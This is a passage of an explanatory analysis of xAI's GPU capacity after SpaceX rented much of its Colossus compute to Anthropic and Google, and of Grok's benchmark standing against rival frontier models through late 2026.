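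More recently, SpaceX offered new tenants the H200s that Anthropic is giving up, which number about as many as Mirae Asset counted at Colossus 1. SpaceX could have given these chips to Grok instead, so xAI apparently still has little use for its older GPUs.

That could change if Grok becomes more popular. SpaceX plans to sell Grok Bot, an AI agent, to companies as a kind of virtual employee. On SpaceX's October investor call, Musk said it was growing faster than any product he had ever seen, but he didn't say how many users it had. He thought it might eventually use most of SpaceX's compute, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

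### What "11 percent utilization" means

Many reports about xAI's spare capacity mention a utilization rate of 11 percent. The figure comes from an internal memo that Business Insider reported on first. In *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, The Information cited a person who had seen the data and explained that it was xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU). FLOPs are the basic calculations that GPUs perform, and the measure compares useful work with the chips' theoretical maximum:

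MFU = calculations the model required ÷ calculations the GPUs could have done at full speed

A GPU can work on Grok all day and still have an MFU of 11 percent if it spends most of that time waiting for data or for other GPUs, so a low MFU doesn't mean that most GPUs are switched off. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* suggests that about 60,000 GPUs were working and 490,000 were idle, but the memo didn't show that.

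Still, 11 percent is very low. No developer gets close to 100 percent, and a researcher at a rival lab told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40 percent. Wccftech put Meta at 43 percent and Google at 46 percent. It also reported that xAI was aiming for 50 percent, with no date.

Tom's Hardware blamed the mixed chips at Colossus 1 for the low figure. They can be only a small part of the cause, because even a badly organized mix would slow that site by only about an eighth. The memo also seems to cover xAI's whole fleet, which The Information put at about 500,000 GPUs, more than twice the number at Colossus 1. Immature software and slow data handling, which Wccftech blamed, are more plausible causes.

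Raising that figure may be another way for xAI to free up GPUs to rent out. At 11 percent, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful work as about 138,000 at 40 percent. If xAI had matched its rivals' efficiency, it could have rented out nearly three quarters of its fleet without slowing Grok's training. No later figure has come out, so nobody outside the company knows how much its efficiency has improved.

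### How many GPUs are left?

The simplest way to estimate how many GPUs are left for Grok is to subtract the rented ones from the total. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) adds up Epoch AI's September estimates for the Memphis sites and gets about 670,000. Anthropic's original contract covered about 325,000 and Google's about 110,000, or about 435,000 together, which leaves about 235,000.

Reflection AI's GPUs must also be subtracted. SpaceX has not said how many Reflection gets, but Wccftech reported that they are GB300s. At $11 per GPU-hour, the middle of SpaceX's recent price range for large customers, Reflection's $150 million a month pays for about 19,000. xAI would then have about 216,000 GPUs left, or 32 percent.

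xAI kept about 40 percent of its total computing power, a larger share than it kept of its GPUs. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, so xAI's remaining GPUs are all at Colossus 2, where each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s.

The total of 670,000 is probably too low. SpaceX's own figure for all its sites at the end of September was 1.7 gigawatts, while Heffernan's total was 1.29 gigawatts. Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips largely from cooling equipment and power supplies, and its estimates can change a lot. It listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts in July and 946 megawatts in August.

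Musk's numbers are higher. Morales reported in late September that SpaceX would add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year for a total of close to 1.44 million, which implies that it already had about 780,000. According to 快科技's *马斯克拼了！狂堆121万颗英伟达最新GPU* (2026), about 1.21 million of the final total would be at Colossus 2. The remaining 230,000 match other counts for Colossus 1, so the figures are at least consistent. Subtracting 230,000 from the 780,000 implies that Colossus 2 had about 550,000 GPUs in September, the number 黄 used to estimate that SpaceX had leased about 40 percent of the site to Anthropic and Google.

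With 780,000 GPUs in total, xAI would have had about 326,000 left in September, or 42 percent.

Neither estimate includes the GPUs in Anthropic's larger contract, whose number is undisclosed. If the extra $1.85 billion a month all pays for additional GPUs at $11 an hour each, it would cover about 230,000 and bring the rented total to about 684,000 in December. That is more than Epoch AI's count for September, so xAI's share now depends on how many GPUs SpaceX has installed since.

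| Estimate | Total GPUs | Rented | Left for xAI | Share left | Source for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, lower count | 670,000 | 454,000 | 216,000 | 32% | Heffernan |
| September 2026, higher count | 780,000 | 454,000 | 326,000 | 42% | Morales |
| December 2026, half of the planned additions | 1,110,000 | 684,000 | 426,000 | 38% | Calculated from Morales |
| December 2026, all of the planned additions | 1,440,000 | 684,000 | 756,000 | 53% | Morales |

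In April, before the rentals, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 806,000 H100-equivalents. In September, after the rentals, xAI had about 546,000 left by the lower count and 824,000 by the higher one. That is between a third less compute than in April and about the same amount. By December it should have more than in April, even if SpaceX has installed only half the GPUs it planned to add.

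Grok shares this compute with Cursor, which also uses Colossus 2, and with X, which needs GPUs for its AI features. Some new machines may be installed but not yet working. The September figures understate what is left for Grok if Google had not yet received all its GPUs or SpaceX had not yet put them into service.

### Did xAI keep its best cluster?

xAI may also have kept its most useful machines together. Epoch AI, relying partly on SpaceX's prospectus, describes three stages at Colossus 2: a cluster of 110,000 GB200s, another of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s. Anthropic rented about 105,000 GPUs there, and Tom Brown described the ones it was adding in June as GB200s. Google rented 110,000. The sizes suggest that Anthropic got nearly all of the first cluster, Google got the second, and xAI kept most of the expansion.

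SpaceX has not confirmed this, and Google's delivery date is a reason to doubt it. Epoch AI thinks the second cluster was ready by April, yet Google agreed to wait until the end of September for the last of its GPUs. SpaceX may have given Google newer machines and kept the second cluster for itself. Either way, the contracts left xAI enough chips of the same type for a training cluster about as large as Colossus 1 and more than twice as powerful.

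Renting out 216,000 of these GPUs at $10 to $12 an hour each would bring in $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion a month. SpaceX would probably have to accept less if it offered them all at once, but even at half that price, xAI gives up more rent in two months than Chkaiban thought Grok earned in a year. A company interested only in rent would have little reason to hold back so many GPUs.

### "Maybe 10%" for training Grok

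On the August investor call, UBS analyst John Hodulik asked how much of the new capacity SpaceX would have to keep for training Grok and how much it could lease. Musk said he expected the training share to fall over time, with far more compute going to inference or to outside customers. He guessed that "maybe 10%" of SpaceX's compute would train Grok.

Musk offered the number to help analysts who needed something to put in their financial models, and he gave no date for it. It covers only training and excludes the GPUs used to run Grok for its users, so it doesn't mean that SpaceX will rent out the other 90 percent.

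The amount of compute depends on SpaceX's total as well as on the share:

Compute for training Grok = training share × total compute

| SpaceX's total compute | Date | 10 percent of it | Equivalent in GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 gigawatts | June 2026 | 140 megawatts | 70,000 |
| 2 gigawatts | December 2026, August forecast | 200 megawatts | 100,000 |
| 10 gigawatts | December 2027, upper end of August forecast | 1,000 megawatts | 500,000 |

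The last column assumes 2 kilowatts per GPU, based on Epoch AI's figures for the second cluster at Colossus 2. If the share stays at 10 percent, the compute for training Grok grows sevenfold between the first row and the last.

If the share of capacity used to train Grok starts higher, the power available for training may fall before it rises. Suppose xAI used 30 percent of the 1.4 gigawatts it had in June, or 420 megawatts, for training. Ten percent of 2 gigawatts would be only 200 megawatts, and at that share SpaceX would need 4.2 gigawatts in total to bring Grok's training back to 420 megawatts. SpaceX has not published the share.

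Two hundred megawatts is not much for a frontier lab in late 2026. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 210 megawatts in October 2025. If Musk's 10 percent already applies, xAI is training Grok with no more power than that one cluster had over a year ago.

In October, however, Musk announced that SpaceX plans to train Grok on a much larger cluster, with 440,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin units. SpaceX plans to finish the cluster, which he called the world's most powerful for training, by the end of June 2027. If each unit draws at least as much power as a GB300, the cluster will need at least about 0.9 gigawatts.

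This is compatible with the 10 percent forecast if SpaceX builds as fast as Musk expects, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 13 a year later. At a steady pace, it would have about 8 gigawatts in the middle of 2027, and the 0.9-gigawatt cluster would be 11 percent of that. If SpaceX had only 5 gigawatts by then, the cluster would be 18 percent, and the company would have to choose between keeping it all for Grok and renting part of it out for immediate income.

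### How xAI compares with its rivals

Ten percent is well below the share AI developers usually spend on training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that roughly half of the industry's compute spending goes to inference, Tom's Hardware reported. The other half would pay for training and research.

But Musk's percentage is of all xAI's GPUs, including those it has rented to other companies, so it isn't directly comparable to Amodei's. In September xAI kept 32 to 42 percent of its GPUs for itself. If it used a tenth of the whole fleet to train Grok, that was about a quarter to a third of the GPUs it kept. The gap may be smaller still, because the half that Amodei assigns to training includes research experiments, and Musk may have meant only the main training runs. Even so, xAI seems to use a smaller share of its own compute for training than the industry average.

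The amounts are harder to compare because rival labs don't publish how much compute they train with, but the sizes of individual sites give a rough idea. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts in November, Colossus 2 at 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824. If Anthropic and OpenAI each used half of their site's capacity for training and research, they would have about 520 and 410 megawatts, two to four times the 140 to 200 megawatts that Musk's forecast implies for Grok in 2026. Both companies also have other sites.

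Anthropic also got more of SpaceX's compute than Grok's training did. Its original contract covered about 0.5 gigawatts, equal to more than 30 percent of SpaceX's total in June.

xAI has a site large enough to compete but may be using only a modest part of it to improve Grok. Epoch AI considers larger single sites helpful for training more capable models. The record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, so an industry-leading cluster can look ordinary within a year or two.

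The planned Rubin cluster would put xAI much closer to the frontier. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated from past trends that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. To reach that with 440,000 units, SpaceX would need each to match 5.7 H100s, a little over twice the speed of its present chips. That is plausible for a new generation, but xAI would also have to use the chips efficiently. At 11 percent utilization, the whole cluster would do about as much useful work as 120,000 of the same chips at a rival with 40 percent utilization.

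## Is Grok still a frontier model?

Grok was a frontier model in August 2026, when Grok 4.6 came within two points of the best model in a leading independent ranking, but it has since fallen behind. By late October at least five models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above it. In November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8, which xAI has so far released only to testers, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. xAI is still training larger models and has bought Cursor to help improve them. Its best chance of catching up is Grok 5, which is more than eight months late.

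### How to compare the models

A frontier lab's models must be at or near the best in the world, but there is no agreed threshold for "near". The most detailed independent record of Grok's position is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score.

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests that have become too easy, so scores from different versions of its index aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave that model 53 points on April 30, six days before Anthropic announced its deal with SpaceX. On the version in use by July, Grok 4.3 scored only 38 and Grok 4.5 scored 54. Comparing Grok 4.5 with the April score would make this 16-point gain look like a single point.

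### Grok 4.5 and 4.6 catch up

xAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8. It has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, described it as the first model that xAI trained with Cursor. Before the release, Musk wrote that early tests put it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus and perhaps ahead of it, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

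He was nearly right. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked Grok behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but ahead of Google's Gemini models and every open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Grok's 54 points put it two behind Opus 4.8 and about six behind the leader.

That position lasted about a week. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored 57. By July 16 Grok 4.5 had dropped to about seventh place. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June.

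Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 and did better. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) attributed much of the improvement to a longer training run, which included AI-generated data meant to improve the model's reasoning. Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just ahead of Kimi K3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5, with 63, and Claude Fable 5, with 62, scored higher. The gain over Grok 4.5 was five points after adjusting for a grading change that had slightly raised all models' scores a week earlier (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

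By this measure, xAI was about a month behind OpenAI, since it matched Sol roughly five weeks after that model's release. Three months into the rentals, Grok was closer to the top than when they began, which counts against Ethan Mollick's worry in May that the Anthropic deal had hurt Grok's place at the frontier.

But these two models are weak evidence of the rentals' effect. The base model behind Grok 4.5 had apparently finished its main training by late May, when Anthropic had only just begun to move into Colossus 1. If renting out GPUs slowed xAI's research, the effect would first appear in the later models.

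### A cheap model for long tasks

Grok's main strength over the summer was its price. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 cost an average of $2.49 per task on a set of programming tasks, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Claude Fable 5. Its score was about the same as GPT-5.5's and just below Fable 5's. xAI charged less per token, and Grok used far fewer tokens per task (1.9 million, compared with more than 6 million for each of the others).

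Grok 4.6 was also efficient on multi-step office projects, taking about 53 steps per project, while Claude Opus 5 took 103 and read four times as much text. Opus 5 did better work, but a company with thousands of routine projects might well prefer the cheaper model.

Grok 4.5 was less impressive as a source of facts. It answered 52 percent of the questions in one knowledge test correctly, up from 35 percent for Grok 4.3. But on the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer 54 percent of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 25 percent. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 16 percent of all questions to about 26 percent.

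The price advantage has also shrunk. xAI has kept its token prices the same since July, but its newer models use more tokens. The average cost per task in the Intelligence Index rose from $0.31 with Grok 4.5 to $0.84 with Grok 4.6. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reported that the next model roughly doubled the cost per task again at its highest effort setting, which would bring it to around $1.70.

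### Grok 4.7 and a harder index

xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21. It has a larger base model than Grok 4.6, with 2.1 trillion parameters according to Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*. It also had a longer period of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

This stage probably caused a delay. Musk had promised the model for September 12, but the software penalized long answers too heavily, so the model stopped too early on hard tasks and didn't check its work properly, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

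xAI's own results put Grok 4.7 near the best models, though not ahead of them. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it beats GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven tests and Claude Fable 5.1 on three. Its largest leads are in legal work and electrical engineering. However, Sol was more than two months old by then, and OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which xAI left out of its main comparison. One of the seven tests also comes from Cursor, which SpaceX owns.

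The same table shows that Grok's standing depends heavily on the test. In August, Grok 4.6 was level with the leading models on an older version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 20 percent and Sol scored 37 percent, although the two had the same overall score in the August index. Grok 4.7 caught up with Sol by scoring 38 percent, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 percent.

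In late October Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index that includes this harder test. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50. If Grok 4.7 was included in the ranking, it scored at most 50 points, at least 8 behind the leader.

Part of that drop comes from changes to the index. Most of the questions are now private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models, and long practical tasks count for more. The change widened the gap between open-weight models and the leader from 3 points to 12 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). Grok 4.6 may have looked closer to the top in August than it was, but Anthropic and OpenAI had also released better models since then.

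The best open-weight model in October was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. Grok 4.7 was therefore at most four points ahead of a model that companies would soon be able to download and run themselves, and may have been behind it. But Google was also eight points behind the leader, and few people would say Google has left the frontier. If Grok 4.7 scored close to 50, it belongs with Google in the second group.

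### Grok 4.8 slips

Grok 4.8 has been delayed. On September 14, Musk wrote that it had 2.5 trillion parameters and would finish its main training that week, then start reinforcement learning. Eight weeks later, on November 10, he announced that it had entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He said rewriting the training software was one reason for the delay. xAI had also extensively revised the sample answers it uses to teach the model how to respond.

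In mid-November Musk promised to release the model to some users of Grok Bot and then refine it for one or two weeks. That time has passed. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) found on November 29 that the model was still in testing, with no price, test results or release date. On December 6 Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, described a rumor that it would appear on December 9. The evidence was a pale "9" in the corner of a teaser image, and xAI had confirmed nothing.

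| Model | Released | Parameters | Score | Behind the best model | Compared with the best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | 1.5 trillion | 54 | About 6 points | Ahead, then 3 points behind from July 16 | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | Fewer than Grok 4.7 | 61 | 2 points | Just ahead | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 2.1 trillion | At most 50, on the harder October index | At least 8 points | At most 4 points ahead | Calculated from Artificial Analysis |
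| Grok 4.8 | In testing | 2.5 trillion | None yet | Not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, by Musk's account | Unknown | Schock |

xAI's delays have grown with each model. Grok 4.6 came five days after the date Musk gave in July. Grok 4.7 was three to four weeks later than he told investors in August, and Grok 4.8 took about two months just to reach a stage he had expected within days. In June he had promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, but xAI released no new flagship model in October or November.

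Musk did not cite a shortage of GPUs as a reason for these delays. He had a motive to leave out a shortage, since he was also defending the rentals to investors. But his explanations are specific and plausible, and xAI probably had about as much compute in the autumn as before the rentals, or up to a third less, so poor software and training mistakes are more likely causes of the delays than the loss of Colossus 1.

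### Where is Grok 5?

At a conference held by the investment firm Baron in November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. He said it would handle text, images, audio and live video, and gave it about a 10 percent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work a person can. He also promised that it would be the smartest AI in the world by every measure, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

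xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In April, after that date had passed, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't specify which would become Grok 5. SpaceX's filings for the IPO confirmed that the model was in training at Colossus 2, the same site where Anthropic was renting GPUs.

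On the August investor call, Musk said Grok 5 should be out before the end of the year. He said xAI would train it on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, which he expected to make it "by far the best engineer." That data is one of the few things xAI has that its competitors can't buy. Detailed records of rocket designs and failures might help a model with engineering, but are less likely to help it write contracts or answer medical questions.

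Musk gave the latest date for Grok 5 in an exchange on X on November 10. Asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he answered, "Not as good". He called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece but thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months, which would be January or February 2027. By December 7 xAI had neither released Grok 5 nor announced a newer date.

Even if Musk is right this time, xAI will match Opus 5.5 about three months after Anthropic released it, whereas in August it was roughly one month behind OpenAI. Opus 5.5 may also no longer be the right comparison by the time xAI catches up. 新智元 reported that people on social media were already sharing work from what they believed was a test version of Opus 5.6, though Anthropic had not confirmed this.

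### Will larger models be enough?

xAI is relying heavily on size. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly:

Training compute = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

The factor of six comes from about two calculations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token. If xAI used the same share of parameters per token and the same amount of training text as for Grok 4.8, a model with 6 trillion parameters would need 2.4 times as much compute as Grok 4.8, and one with 10 trillion would need four times as much.

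A larger model also costs more to run. At 10 trillion parameters, each token would take about four times as many calculations as with Grok 4.8. xAI's best selling point has been its low price, but it would have to charge more, accept a lower profit, or use the model mainly to train smaller ones.

Size explains only part of Grok's progress. Grok 4.5 was three times as large as Grok 4.3 and scored 16 points higher, but it also had Cursor's data. Grok 4.6 gained another five points, largely through longer and better training. Other developers are getting more out of smaller models. The Chinese company Zhipu recently released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and passes text through some of its layers repeatedly. It reportedly performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

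The rewritten software may matter as much as the extra parameters. xAI's engineers spent six to eight months rewriting in C and C++ the software that trains and runs its models. These languages give programmers close control over the hardware. The old system used JAX, a programming library from Google, and SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

If the new software raised xAI's GPU utilization from the 11 percent in the internal memo to the 40 percent that good competitors reach, the same machines would do more than three times as much work. That would help Grok far more than getting Colossus 1 back. But xAI has not published any results, and Grok 4.8, the first model trained this way, is late and, by Musk's account, not the best. The rewrite may have delayed xAI by months in 2026 for an advantage that will only appear in 2027.

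### Who builds Grok now?

All of Musk's co-founders had left xAI by the end of March 2026, before the rentals to Anthropic and Google began. They didn't leave because of the rentals, though their departure may have made it easier to give up GPUs. Grok's scores rose sharply in the following months, so losing the co-founders clearly didn't stop the work. It is too early to know how much their departure hurt, because researchers often shape a model long before its release, and the co-founders may have influenced the one behind Grok 4.5.

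SpaceX has filled some of the gap with its own engineers, who had written software for Starlink and Starship before helping with the rewrite. They are probably very good at making programs fast and reliable, which xAI badly needed. They have less experience in deciding what to train a model on or how to reward it, and mistakes in those decisions delayed Grok 4.7.

Cursor is the larger addition. Its coding tool records what a user asked for, which changes the AI proposed and whether the user kept them. An AI developer can train a model on thousands of these examples and reward it for the kind of code people accept. xAI used Cursor's data in Grok 4.5 before the purchase, which probably helps explain why Grok became good at programming so quickly.

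Cursor also brings engineers, customers and a place to sell Grok. Gwynne Shotwell told investors in August that she looked forward to combining the two companies' engineering and sales teams, and xAI released Grok 4.7 in Cursor on the first day. The $60 billion price is the strongest sign that SpaceX means to stay in the AI model business. A company that only wanted to rent out GPUs could have spent the same amount on about 1.5 gigawatts of new data centers, at a typical cost of $41 million per megawatt.

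SpaceX paid in its own shares, so the purchase is somewhat weaker evidence than the same sum in cash would be. Cursor could also do well with other companies' models, so SpaceX might profit from it even if Grok fell further behind.

### How much do people use Grok?

Shotwell said on the August call that token use had tripled after the release of Grok 4.5 and that feedback from businesses was very positive. SpaceX did not give the number of tokens. The increase fits with the model's better scores and low price, but it started from a low base. Sales in May were estimated at no more than $1 billion a year, so even if they had also tripled, they would come to less than $3 billion a year, while Anthropic's rent will be $3.1 billion a month.

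xAI is still improving its products for businesses. In late November it let Grok Bot hand over tasks between agents in the workplace chat program Slack and added support for a recruiting system, and the price of some of its tools for agents fell by up to half, Big Hat Group reported. A lab that was winding down would hardly bother with recruiting software. The price cuts, though, suggest that xAI still has to work to attract customers.

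### Is a great model a better business than rent?

Cory Johnson, chief market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, thinks SpaceX has spare capacity because Grok has not impressed customers in a very competitive market. He said renting it out helps in the short run but a great model would be the better business over time, according to *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*, an NPR report republished by Michigan Public.

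Anthropic's results partly support Johnson's argument. It sold about $17 billion of services in the third quarter, more than twice the revenue of SpaceX's whole AI segment, and it has far more than two customers. A company with an outstanding model can also raise its prices or sell new products, while a landlord's income depends on how scarce GPUs are. But SpaceX's AI segment made a small operating profit that quarter, while Anthropic made a small loss. Anthropic would have earned more than the segment without its donation charges, so the comparison still favors the company with the model, though by less than Johnson's argument suggests.

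But Johnson was talking about a *great* model, and SpaceX doesn't have one at the moment. A model that is only slightly better than the best free alternative is a much worse business, because customers will switch as soon as the price rises. For now, renting a GPU to Anthropic almost certainly earns SpaceX more than using it to sell Grok.

The best reply to Johnson is that the rent can pay for a better model. In the same August NPR report, Kathleen Curlee of Georgetown University said SpaceX's AI work was "basically eating up" the profits from Starlink. One quarter later, the rent had turned the AI segment's loss into a small profit while xAI continued to develop Grok.

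Rent from Anthropic and Google could pay for the planned training cluster of 440,000 Rubin units in a little over ten months. The cluster needs at least 0.9 gigawatts, which would cost about $37 billion at the typical price per megawatt, and the rent will bring in about $3.6 billion a month after running costs. Few labs can finance a training site without selling more shares, borrowing against uncertain sales of their models, or depending on a larger company.

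Unlike ordinary rentals, this plan helps a competitor. Anthropic uses the GPUs to serve customers Grok might otherwise have won, and it can spend what it earns from them on the next Claude. xAI therefore has to improve faster than Anthropic, but since August it has improved more slowly. Refusing to rent would not have stopped Anthropic for long, because it was already looking for GPUs elsewhere, and xAI would have had less money and more idle machines.

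SpaceX also needs a good model in case its tenants leave. It told the SEC that it could use the returned capacity for its own models, but doing so is only worthwhile if people want to use those models. A popular Grok would give SpaceX another way to earn money from the same GPUs and a stronger position when Anthropic asks for a lower rent. With Grok as it is now, SpaceX would probably have to look for another tenant, as it is already doing for the H200s that Anthropic is giving up.
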